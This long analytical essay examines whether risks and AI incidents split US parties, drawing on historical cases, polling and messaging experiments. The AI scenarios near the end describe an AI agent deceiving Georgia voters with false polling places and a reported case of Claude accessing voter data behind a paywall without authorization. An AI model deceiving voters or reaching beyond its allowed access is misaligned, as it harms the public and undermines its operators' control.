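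Reagan's officials were divided over the ozone treaty. His interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a strong treaty, and in June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge one. Reagan sided with the treaty's supporters. The economic case was strong enough without the personal motive writers often mention, his recent skin cancer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official estimate that the ozone treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, or $170 for every dollar. The estimate was about $65 per dollar even if no other country joined, a return that few climate policies have appeared to offer a country acting alone.

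Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In February 1988 three senators, two of them Republicans, asked DuPont to keep its 1975 promise, and the company refused in early March. The Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0 on March 14. The next day a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Later agreements brought the end of production in rich countries forward to 1996.

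Some Republicans tried to reopen the question in 1995. Tom DeLay, a leader of the new House majority, proposed repealing the ban on CFCs, and a House subcommittee heard from skeptics of the science. The effort failed. Chemical companies had already invested in substitutes and would have lost money if CFCs had come back. The timing of DeLay's proposal, a few months before the deadline, may have contributed to its failure as much as anything scientists said.

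A later vote suggests that the Montreal Protocol's design didn't guarantee agreement between the parties. In 2016 its members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The Senate approved this amendment in 2022 by 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor, 27 against, and no Democrat opposed. American manufacturers supported it, as they had supported the original treaty. Republicans may have split because the danger was now climate change, which had divided the parties for years. However, the Senate had also become more partisan on almost everything since it approved the original treaty in 1988, and some Republicans objected mainly to the easier terms for China.

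### Modified food and sexual deepfakes

Genetically modified food has worried Americans for decades without dividing them by party. In a 2016 Pew survey, 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought it was worse for health than other food. Agreement between the parties does not guarantee that the public has understood the evidence. In an earlier pair of Pew surveys, 88% of scientists but only 37% of the public considered genetically modified food safe to eat.

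Food companies spent heavily to defeat state proposals to label genetically modified food. When Congress replaced stricter state rules with a national labeling law in 2016, there were members of both parties on each side, so industry opposition doesn't always lead to a party fight. Consumers could also buy other food without waiting for Congress to act.

Sexual deepfakes are AI-generated images that make a real person appear naked or in a sexual act. The Take It Down Act made publishing them without consent a federal crime and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored it. The Senate passed it without objection, the House passed it by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Large technology companies supported it. Civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse the removal rule to silence lawful speech, but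 neither party took up their complaint.

A lopsided vote can make Congress look closer to acting than it is. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package on children's online safety that would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. Meta lobbied against it, Republican leaders in the House had doubts about its effect on speech, and that Congress ended without a House vote on it.

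### Two dangers that everyone had heard of

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. As 2000 approached, people worried about banks, aircraft and power grids. Gallup found in December 1998 that about a third of Americans expected major problems. American businesses and governments spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. A Republican, Bob Bennett, led the Senate's special committee on the problem, and a Democrat, Chris Dodd, was his deputy.

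The parties did fight over lawsuits. In May 1999 the House voted 236 to 190, largely along party lines, to limit companies' liability for failures caused by the year 2000 date change. Clinton threatened a veto, but a compromise passed in July by 404 to 24. Legislators disagreed about who should pay, but they did not conclude that the danger was imaginary, as solution aversion might have led them to do. This evidence covers only Congress, and ordinary voters may have divided in ways that nobody measured.

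Airport security after September 11 followed a similar course, and neither party's leaders disputed that hijacking was a real threat. The Senate voted 100 to 0 in October 2001 to make passenger screeners federal employees. House Republican leaders preferred private contractors under federal supervision, and the House rejected the Senate's version by four votes. Two weeks later, the House accepted a compromise, 410 to 9, that made most screeners federal employees.

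### Candidate causes, case by case

The table marks five features that might explain why a risk did not divide the parties. An "expert venue" means that specialists in an agency or on a board made the main decisions. Several of the marks are matters of judgment. Climate change is included for contrast.

| Risk | Low salience | Cheap remedy | Industry consent | Expert venue | Victims on both sides | Divided the parties? |
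|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Ozone layer | No | Yes | From 1986 | Partly | Yes | No |
| Modified food | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Year-2000 problem | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only over lawsuits |
| Airport security, 2001 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Only over screeners' employer |
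| HPV vaccine | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

None of these features is sufficient or necessary to prevent a split. Every risk had potential victims in both parties, including the two that became partisan. The HPV vaccine became partisan even though it was a cheap remedy with an enthusiastic manufacturer, and the manufacturer's enthusiasm caused much of the trouble. The year-2000 repairs were expensive, food companies opposed labels, and Congress dealt with deepfakes itself, yet the parties did not divide over any of these risks. Low salience comes closest to explaining the results, because both partisan risks were prominent, but ozone, the year-2000 problem and hijacking were also prominent and did not divide the parties.

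Visible support for the remedy from politicians in both parties may matter more than the causes in the table. The cases of Reagan, Cruz and Klobuchar, and Bennett and Dodd fit this explanation, and Perry's is the obvious exception. However, politicians like to join causes that are already popular, so shared sponsorship may result from agreement rather than produce it. Reagan's decision is better evidence than most because he overruled members of his own administration.

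### The problem with counting quiet risks

Low salience also creates a selection problem. Suppose there are 1,000 technological risks. Most people have never heard of 950 of them, and 2% of those divide the parties. The other 50 are famous, and half of those divide the parties.

| | Number | Divide the parties | Stay bipartisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure risks | 950 | 19 | 931 |
| Famous risks | 50 | 25 | 25 |
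| All risks | 1,000 | 44 | 956 |

For an incident that frightens the whole country, the relevant rate of partisan division is 50%, not the 4.4% found by counting every risk. Studying only bipartisan risks would also mislead, because 97% of them were obscure. A researcher might credit cheap remedies or sensible regulators for the lack of partisan conflict when nobody had tried to start any. Jacobson and colleagues' study of early state AI laws has a related weakness because it left out failed bills.

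The share of technological risks that divided the parties is unknown. Journalists cover fights, so a risk may be famous because the parties are fighting over it, while a risk they agree about drops out of the news once Congress has acted. This would make famous risks look more divisive than they were when people first heard of them.

The best cases for avoiding the selection problem are therefore risks that alarmed the public before politicians had settled on a response. Hijacking and the year-2000 problem both qualify, and the Antarctic ozone hole probably does too. In all three cases, legislators soon had a specific remedy to debate, and neither party had to give up much that its supporters valued to adopt it. Politicians also had little to gain from denying the danger of hijacking, because the hijackers were foreign enemies, or of the year-2000 problem, because everyone would soon see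 whether the computers worked. These cases show that fame alone doesn't make a risk partisan, but they can't show how often famous risks stay bipartisan, because they were chosen partly for having ended well.

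## Which features of an AI incident raise or lower the odds

To avoid choosing cases by their outcomes, researchers can start with a whole class of sudden events, such as mass shootings or nuclear accidents, and measure opinion after each one. Political scientists call these focusing events. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) uses the political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition, in which a focusing event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Researchers have mostly studied whether such events change what politicians pay attention to, and less often whether the parties moved apart.

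Birkland's work also suggests that an event changes opinion more when people had paid little attention to the issue beforehand. That was still true of AI in June 2026, when few voters ranked it among their top issues, but it is less true after a midterm campaign in which both parties talked about it. Research on guns, an issue on which most people chose a side long ago, may therefore be a better guide to the next AI incident than it would have been to the Hugging Face break-in.

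### Mass shootings and settled opinions

According to Baxter-King, the United States averaged 8.4 mass shootings a year between 2014 and 2023, nearly five more than in the previous decade. Researchers have many shootings to compare but still disagree about the effect.

Newman and Hartman, in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, combined records of shootings with large surveys and found that people who lived nearer to a shooting were more supportive of stricter gun control, whichever party they belonged to. How recent, large and frequent the shootings were also mattered. By contrast, according to Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019), David Barney and Brian Schaffner found that Democrats became more supportive of gun control after a shooting and Republicans less supportive, with no net change.

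Baxter-King notes that studies of gun violence have reached different results even from the same data. These studies should be read with care, partly because averages can hide opposite shifts in the two parties. If support for gun control rises by four points among Democrats near a shooting and falls by four among Republicans, the average change in an evenly divided town is zero, but the partisan gap widens by eight points.

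Even very sympathetic, visible victims may not settle an argument about AI. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. A national panel survey from immediately afterward, summarized in PoliSciData's *Mass Shootings Don't Boost Gun Control Support*, found no polarization and no significant rise in support for gun control in any political or demographic group.

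Legislators don't always respond to a crisis by tightening the rules. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) found that a mass shooting led to about 15% more firearm bills in the state's legislature over the following year. Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws loosening gun restrictions after a shooting.

Party leaders seem to have little influence over public opinion on guns. PsyPost's *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* describes research on three ways Republican leaders respond to a shooting. They can offer "thoughts and prayers," blame mental illness and crime, or call for red-flag laws, which let courts temporarily take guns from people who seem dangerous. Which response they chose hardly affected public opinion on gun reform. Leaders had more influence over opinion on COVID-19, probably because people had not yet formed opinions about it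 in January 2020.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent harm to anyone's health. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the following months, including a Harris series on whether to build more nuclear plants.

| Harris poll | Supporters' lead over opponents |
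|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The autumn dip came when President Carter's commission of inquiry published its report, so the inquiry may have revived the alarm. Yet the share of people who called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe hardly changed, from 64% in October 1978 to 67% a week after the accident. According to the review, the accident could support either view. Optimists noted that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while pessimists thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

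The review doesn't break these polls down by party. An ambiguous accident lets people keep the views they had, and it divides the parties only if those views already follow party lines.

After a tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Pew Research Center's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Rises Amid Japanese Crisis* found that 39% of Americans supported more nuclear power, down from 47% the previous October. Support was 49% among Republicans and 31% among Democrats. This 18-point gap was similar to October's, so the accident seems to have lowered support without dividing the parties further. However, the poll could easily have missed a moderate change in the gap. If both polls reached about 300 supporters of each party, the margin of error on that change is about 11 points.

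*Partisan amplification of risk* (Yeo, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2014) compared national samples from before and after Fukushima and found that conservatives saw less risk in nuclear power afterward. Media use strengthened the effect. This seems to conflict with the Pew result, but unlike Pew, Yeo and colleagues asked about risk rather than building plants, and compared people by ideology rather than party.

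Boscarino (2016) provides the most direct evidence that news of a danger can make one party more favorable to the technology involved. In a Marist Poll experiment, some people read about nuclear power in general, and others were also reminded of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima. The reminder did not make most groups' attitudes significantly more negative, and Republicans who read it were more likely to support nuclear power and call it safe. However, people may react differently to a new accident than to a reminder of an old one.

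Even then, the parties could agree on a policy. Langer Research reported in April 2011 that most Democrats and most Republicans opposed building new nuclear plants, although opposition was higher among Democrats.

Countries also reacted differently to the same accident. After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power rose sizably in Canada and Sweden, barely moved in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. Latré and colleagues analyzed a survey of 23,331 people in 41 countries soon after Fukushima. Support for nuclear power fell more in countries closer to Japan and in those that were building reactors, while press freedom made no difference. They treat reactor construction as a sign that a country was already debating nuclear power. If so, the larger drop in those countries is hard to reconcile with the idea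 that events matter most on neglected issues. Respondents had to recall their views from before the accident, however, and the survey doesn't show how each country's parties reacted.

### Oil spills and wildfires

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico began in April 2010. Pew found that support for more offshore drilling fell from 63% that February to 44% in June, then recovered to 57% by March 2011 as gasoline prices rose. During the recovery, support rose by nearly 20 points among both Democrats and Republicans. The parties were still 35 points apart at the end, which shows that people can disagree strongly about an issue and still respond to the same news in the same way.

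Wildfires had a more partisan effect in California. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) compared how neighborhoods voted on climate-related ballot measures before and after nearby fires. Support rose by five to six percentage points within five kilometers of a recent fire, but almost all of the increase was in Democratic areas. This is unusually good evidence because it counts votes instead of survey answers. But it counts them by neighborhood, so it can't show how individual Republicans voted.

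Dunlap and colleagues' review found no consistent effect of extreme weather on climate views. Fires near Republican towns may have little effect on residents' views because residents don't connect the fires with climate change. If so, an AI incident with an undisputed cause might have a larger effect.

### A graded list of features

The table lists features of an AI incident that may widen or narrow the partisan gap in concern about AI, whichever party is more worried. The list is based on these studies and the earlier evidence on leaders, remedies and blame. "Experimental" means researchers randomly varied something close to the feature. "Comparative" means they compared real events, places or periods. "Conjectural" means the prediction comes from theory or from one or two cases.

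| Feature | Likely effect on the gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI already divides the parties | Widens | Comparative, plus one experiment |
| Clear cause | Narrows | Comparative, weak |
| Visible victims | Narrows slightly, if at all | Comparative, mixed |
| Victims mostly from one party | Widens | Comparative |
| Foreign culprit | Narrows | Comparative, mixed |
| Domestic company at fault | Narrows if neither party defends it | Conjectural |
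| Election close | Widens | Comparative |
| Party in office | Affects which party worries more | Comparative |
| Rival party leaders speak first | Widens | Experimental on who speaks, conjectural on order |
| Experts or both parties speak first | Narrows | Experimental on who speaks, conjectural on order |
| Remedy costly to one party's supporters or values | Widens | Experimental, small samples |
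| Remedy aimed at an unpopular company | Narrows | Conjectural |
| Emergency powers | Widens | Conjectural |
| Independent inquiry | Narrows if both parties accept it | Conjectural |
| Violence by opponents of AI | Widens | Conjectural |

**Cause and culprit.** People can still argue about why an AI system did something after investigators establish what it did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face break-in, dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames OpenAI for using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. A Republican who dislikes OpenAI can accept this account and want the company penalized without believing that AI in general is hard to control. Blaming a company may therefore keep the parties agreed on punishment but do little to help them agree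 about the larger danger.

Politicians have less reason to excuse an AI attack if the culprit is foreign. But Myrick's China experiment and the war with Iran suggest that a foreign culprit doesn't guarantee agreement between the parties. Both parties might also conclude from a foreign AI attack that America needs more powerful AI.

**Elections and the party in office.** Myrick's evidence on elections is about presidential approval, not views of a risk. A change in the party in office may matter mainly because it reverses which side is alarmed, as happened between Ebola and COVID-19. The blame experiments measured who people held responsible, not how dangerous they thought hurricanes were.

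**Who speaks first.** Flores and colleagues varied who sponsored a plan, but no experiment described so far tested whether speaking first helps. It seems likely to, since people with no opinion have nothing to weigh against the first one they hear. But early speakers can be wrong. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that a spokesman for the plant's owner said there was no risk of a meltdown, shortly before federal regulators said one was possible. In later polls, majorities accused the company of hiding the danger.

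Campbell and Kay's experiments and the work of Jacobson and colleagues on partisan triggers suggest that the choice of remedy affects how much an incident polarizes people. A rule that costs only a few unpopular companies should divide people less than one that raises everyone's electricity bills or threatens jobs in Republican states. The allies that AI safety advocates choose also matter. *Lessons from Three Mile Island* recommends finding some, but warns that joining campaigns against discrimination and job losses could make advocates look left-wing. Its author considers a single accident weak evidence.

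**Emergency powers.** A president might respond to an AI disaster by shutting down data centers or taking control of a company's models. That would start a second dispute, about how much power the president should have. Even a Democrat who is terrified of AI could object to President Trump controlling the most capable systems. Solution aversion predicts that some Democrats who object to the remedy would then begin to doubt the danger.

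An inquiry may help mostly in cases where the parties would have cooperated anyway. The commission on the September 11 attacks had five Republicans and five Democrats, agreed on its report in 2004, and led to a law reorganizing the intelligence agencies that the Senate passed 89 to 2. In 2021, Senate Republicans blocked a similar commission on the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Its membership would have been balanced in much the same way, but this time one party had far more to lose from the findings.

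### Attacks on AI executives

An incident can affect concern about AI without involving an AI failure. On April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman and then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters, according to federal charges reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Officials said he was carrying a document that referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and seemed to list other AI executives. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

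*After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counted gunfire two days after the firebombing of Altman's home as a second attack, though Fortune (2026) cautioned that the circumstances were unclear. A few days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and he found a note reading "No data centers."

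An attack like this could tie concern about AI to one party, but people would first have to associate the attacker with those who warn about AI, and then associate those people with a party. The first step began within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite." PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its online forum. None explicitly called for violence, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026).

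The second step was harder in April, because people did not yet associate "doomers" with Democrats. Republican voters were almost as likely as Democrats to say that AI was moving too fast, and some of Krishnan's critics pointed out that AI executives had also warned of disaster. In September, Trump called the campaign against AI a Democratic hoax, so a similar attack would now be easier to blame on Democrats. Republicans who worry about AI might then keep quiet to avoid sounding like the attacker's allies.

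The civil rights era offers some precedent. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters toward the Democrats, while violent protests moved them away. But a lone attacker is much weaker evidence about a movement than a riot. No poll seems to have measured how each party reacted to the attack on Altman's home, so its effect on the partisan gap is unknown.

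Attacks on AI leaders may also have only a small effect on partisan polarization. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, argued that violence and threats against politicians of both parties had increased, and that something other than AI must explain the increase. Jasmine Sun, in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), linked the attacks more to anger at billionaires and elites than to AI safety. That anger exists in both parties. If she is right, more attacks might divide people by trust in institutions instead of by party.

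### A power failure caused by an AI agent

Suppose that in February 2027 an AI agent managing part of the electricity grid wrongly disconnects power lines in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Three million homes lose heat for two days, and 40 people die. The operator's records show which commands the agent sent, but not why it sent them.

Most features of this incident favor agreement between the parties. The victims are visible and come from both parties, the next national election is 21 months away, and the culprit is a company. Congress could require a person to approve an agent's riskiest commands, which would cost little compared with the damage. Because the president is a Republican and Democrats control Congress, neither party could easily deny responsibility.

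Concern about AI would probably rise among both Democrats and Republicans, and it might last longer than it did after the Hugging Face break-in because everyone in two states would have felt the cold. The gap between the parties would change least if the first officials on television were engineers and the governors of the two states.

An older argument about energy is the greatest danger to this agreement. When much of Texas lost power in February 2021, Governor Greg Abbott went on Fox News and blamed wind and solar power, although failures in the natural gas system accounted for more of the loss. After an AI blackout, some Democrats would blame data centers for straining the grid, and some Republicans would blame the closing of coal plants. People could then split by party even if they agreed about whether AI agents are safe. But the Texas legislature later passed a law with hardly any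 opposition that required power plants to prepare for winter, so a partisan argument in the first week need not prevent a practical remedy.

The prediction is weakest on what Trump would do. If he called the blackout sabotage, or said that reports of an AI failure were another hoax, many of his supporters would no longer be sure that AI caused it. They could not deny that the power had gone out, but almost nobody can check the cause in a grid operator's records.

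### An AI-assisted election scandal

Suppose in late October 2028 an AI agent working for a Democratic consultant sends two million Georgians personal messages, some of which give Republicans the wrong polling place. The Democrat wins Georgia by 8,000 votes, and with it the presidency. The consultant says nobody told the agent to lie.

Nearly every feature of the incident now makes partisan division more likely. The victims belong to one party, and the culprit worked for the other. Nobody can establish how many people didn't vote because of the messages. Any remedy that affects the result, such as a new election, would take the presidency away from someone. Party leaders would speak within the hour, and few people would accept an inquiry led by the other party.

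Republicans would be more alarmed in this case. If concern about AI in elections rose from 60% to 62% among Democrats and from 50% to 75% among Republicans, the gap (Democrats minus Republicans) would go from +10 to −13 points. That is a polarizing effect of −23 points, even though the parties would end up 3 points further apart. If the consultant had been a Republican, the same incident would probably have alarmed Democrats more. Either way, people might come to fear the other party's use of AI without worrying any more about AI that nobody controls.

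In a small real case, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported on October 25, nine days before the 2026 midterms, that Claude had taken Georgia data on its own. Anthropic said the model had obtained only total counts, had not entered the voter registration system and had not changed any records, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026). By October 27, the Georgia secretary of state's office was saying the information had been free on its public website, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026).

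The company and the state disagreed about a basic fact within two days, even though neither claimed that Claude had affected any votes. Anthropic and Georgia's elections were already partisan subjects. With 8,000 votes at stake, a similar disagreement about a paywall could have turned into a theory about a stolen election.

A large partisan gap is a fairly safe prediction in this scenario, partly because Americans already divide over disputed elections, so the gap would be weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems. To find out what AI had added, a researcher would need to compare the reaction with the reaction to a similar scandal involving ordinary junk mail.

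### Why the features can't simply be added up

Several features on the list tend to occur together. For example, an approaching election makes party leaders speak sooner and makes them less willing to accept an inquiry, so treating these three features as independent would overstate their combined effect. No one has measured how much each feature matters for AI.

If an incident starts with even odds of widening the gap by at least ten points, and three unfavorable features each double those odds, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If each feature raises the odds by only 30%, they become about 2.2 to 1, or 69%. Two careful people could therefore agree on the direction of every effect in the table and still give considerably different probabilities.

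## What has been shown to reduce partisan gaps on risk

After an AI incident, officials and advocates can choose what to say and who says it. Researchers have tested many such choices, mostly on climate change and COVID-19 vaccines. Most of these trials measured whether a message raised concern or support, which doesn't show whether it narrowed the partisan gap, because to do that a message has to move the less worried party more than the other.

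### Facts usually move both parties together

Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, report ten experiments with 85,191 responses from Americans between 2020 and 2022. In one, vaccinated people who had not had a booster read that doctors expected a winter surge and that boosters protect against severe illness. Their intention to get one rose by more than eight points, with similar increases in both parties. In another, support for requiring masks only of unvaccinated people rose from 24% to 30% when people learned that federal health officials recommended it, and the effect again did not differ by party. Baxter-King and colleagues describe the parties as moving "in parallel" because they start in different places but shift by about the same amount. But in two of the five experiments with factual information, they could not rule out a ten-point difference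 in how far the parties shifted.

Climate messages show much the same pattern. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messages side by side in one large experiment on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by one to four points, with little difference between the parties. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. According to an unofficial online summary, the largest effect on belief in climate change was 3.1 points, about 14% of the gap between the parties. That message moved Democrats too, but even if it had moved only Republicans, most of the gap would have remained.

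*Safety Messaging Boosts Parental Vaccination Intention for Children Ages 5–11* reports that a short message about vaccine safety closed a partisan gap. Republican parents' average intention score rose from 1.10 to 3.13, while Democratic parents' score rose only from 2.60 to 2.87. The message may have addressed a worry that Republican parents had and Democratic parents mostly didn't. But the near-tripling is far larger than any effect in the megastudies, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

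A message that shifts opinion equally in both parties can still matter for policy. If 70% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support an AI rule, a message that adds eight points in each party leaves the gap at 25 points but gives the rule majority support in both.

### Messages from a party's own side

If people trust their own party's figures, a Republican might persuade other Republicans whom a scientist can't. Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues tested this idea with online climate videos in 2019, in an experiment described by The Journalist's Resource. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, an evangelical scientist and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman who once called climate change "hooey." The researchers showed the videos for a month in randomly chosen zip codes in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. They then surveyed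 1,600 people, half of them in zip codes that had received the videos.

| | Without the videos | With the videos | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: global warming is real | 87% | 93% | +6 |
| Republicans: global warming is real | 33% | 40% | +7 |
| Partisan gap (D − R) | +54 | +53 | −1 |
| Democrats: humans cause it | 76% | 85% | +9 |
| Republicans: humans cause it | 19% | 29% | +10 |
| Partisan gap (D − R) | +57 | +56 | −1 |

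The videos worked on Republicans, as their makers intended, but they worked about as well on Democrats. With 540 Republicans and 418 Democrats in the sample, the margin of error on the change in each gap is about ten points, so a moderate narrowing or widening is possible. The gap may have narrowed on a third question, because the share of Republicans who thought warming would harm future generations was 16 points higher with the videos, and The Journalist's Resource mentions no similar rise among Democrats. The campaign also had an easier audience than most campaigns would. According to Grist, it aimed the videos at conservatives whose climate beliefs were already in the middle of the range.

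Vaccine trials used more prominent Republicans. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican politicians, including Donald Trump, endorse the vaccine scored about 6% higher on intention to get it than a control group, and 7% higher than those who saw Democrats endorse it. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) found that unvaccinated Trump voters who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get it. That study had only 387 participants in three groups, so the true effect could be much smaller.

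A trial that counted vaccinations is more valuable than one that measured only intentions, which are easy to state. In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) cut a 27-second advertisement from Trump's Fox News interviews and spent almost $100,000 showing it on YouTube in randomly chosen counties in October 2021. The advertisement led to an estimated 103 extra vaccinations in the average county where it was shown, or about 104,000 across all 1,014 such counties, at a cost of roughly a dollar each.

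That would be very cheap, but the estimate is highly uncertain. With a standard error of 79, the result is consistent with anything from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more. When Larsen and colleagues measured vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight, the result was no longer significant even by their lenient standard. The effect was also weaker in the counties where Trump was most popular, which is odd if the advertisement worked by reaching his most loyal supporters. If it did work, it probably narrowed the partisan gap in vaccination, since about 60% of unvaccinated adults at the time were Republicans, but county totals can't confirm who got the shots.

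A polarizing messenger can also put off the other party. In October 2020, Baxter-King and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to take a hypothetical vaccine. Adding that Trump endorsed it made strong Republicans more willing and Democrats less willing, and lowered overall willingness by nine points. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised overall willingness by about five and a half points, without a clear party difference. The following April, endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama each lowered intentions to get vaccinated by around ten points among people who were still unvaccinated, a group that included Democrats.

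Trump's October endorsement narrowed the partisan gap by raising willingness among Republicans and lowering it among Democrats. Public health officials would be unlikely to consider that a success. An AI safety campaign that relied on a divisive Republican could also narrow the gap partly by making Democrats suspicious.

### Moral reframing and its replications

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the audience's values instead of the speaker's. Feinberg and Willer (2013) popularized it in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes*. They argued that environmental campaigns usually appeal to preventing harm, which liberals emphasize, but that conservatives might respond better to appeals to purity. After reading about how pollution contaminates bodies and places, conservatives expressed environmental attitudes close to those of liberals, though the experiment had only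 about 300 participants.

Later results are mixed. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* describes a preregistered replication that tested separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity. According to Chen (2026), the replication found no effect on environmental intentions. A purity message did better in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. The message included a question about whether "America's treasures" should be kept pure and sacred. It raised Republicans' financial support for climate causes by seven points, with an uncertainty range of two to eleven. Most of the other interventions had little effect on Republicans, including one that highlighted politicians of both parties celebrating an infrastructure law together.

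Goldwert and colleagues' most effective message described successful climate campaigns and how good it feels to join one. It raised public advocacy by ten points among all participants and by nine among Democrats. Most of the messages did little among Republicans. If this one did too, choosing it for its average effect would have widened the partisan gap.

In *Red, blue, and morally alike* (2026), Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues question the premise of moral reframing. In three experiments with 3,455 people, most liberals and conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Climate messages matched to a person's actual top value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but mismatched messages backfired among moderates and conservatives. An advocate who assumes that every Republican wants to hear about purity, or about beating China, may therefore do worse than one who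 talks about people getting hurt. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* reports that tailoring also did not make conservatives trust scientists more in a 2025 experiment by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens.

### What experts agree on

Telling people that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing warming changes their view of what scientists think, but usually changes their own beliefs and policy views much less. In *Scientific agreement can neutralize politicization of facts* (2018), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach tested this message on 6,301 Americans and found that liberals and conservatives moved closer together in their estimates of how many scientists agree.

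*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 interventions in 63 countries. The final sample was 59,508 people, surveyed between July 2022 and July 2023 (*The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*). The best intervention raised belief in climate change by 2.3%, and a different one raised policy support by 2.6%. The effects were mostly limited to people who weren't skeptical to begin with, so they would tend to maintain or widen the gap between believers and skeptics. Results also varied by country. A statement of scientific consensus raised policy support in Romania and lowered it in Canada (Anthropocene, *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences*, 2024).

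A more basic problem with applying this approach to AI is that experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. An honest consensus statement would have to make a narrower claim, for example that investigators agree on what an AI system did during an incident.

### Deliberation, and disliking the other side less

In September 2019, about 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, health care and other issues in small groups with moderators. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes this experiment, called America in One Room. Participants read balanced briefing papers and questioned experts from both sides. Compared with a control group that stayed at home, the Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the most divisive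 proposals and disliked the other party less. For instance, Republican support for making unauthorized immigrants leave before they could apply to stay roughly halved.

These changes are much larger than any short message has produced, and they narrowed partisan gaps instead of shifting both parties by the same amount. A follow-up about a year later found lasting differences in participants' voting and political engagement. But the method takes days per person, and people who accept such an invitation may be unusually willing to listen. After an AI incident, a few hundred citizens could deliberate about licensing, but the other 260 million adults would still be following the incident through the news.

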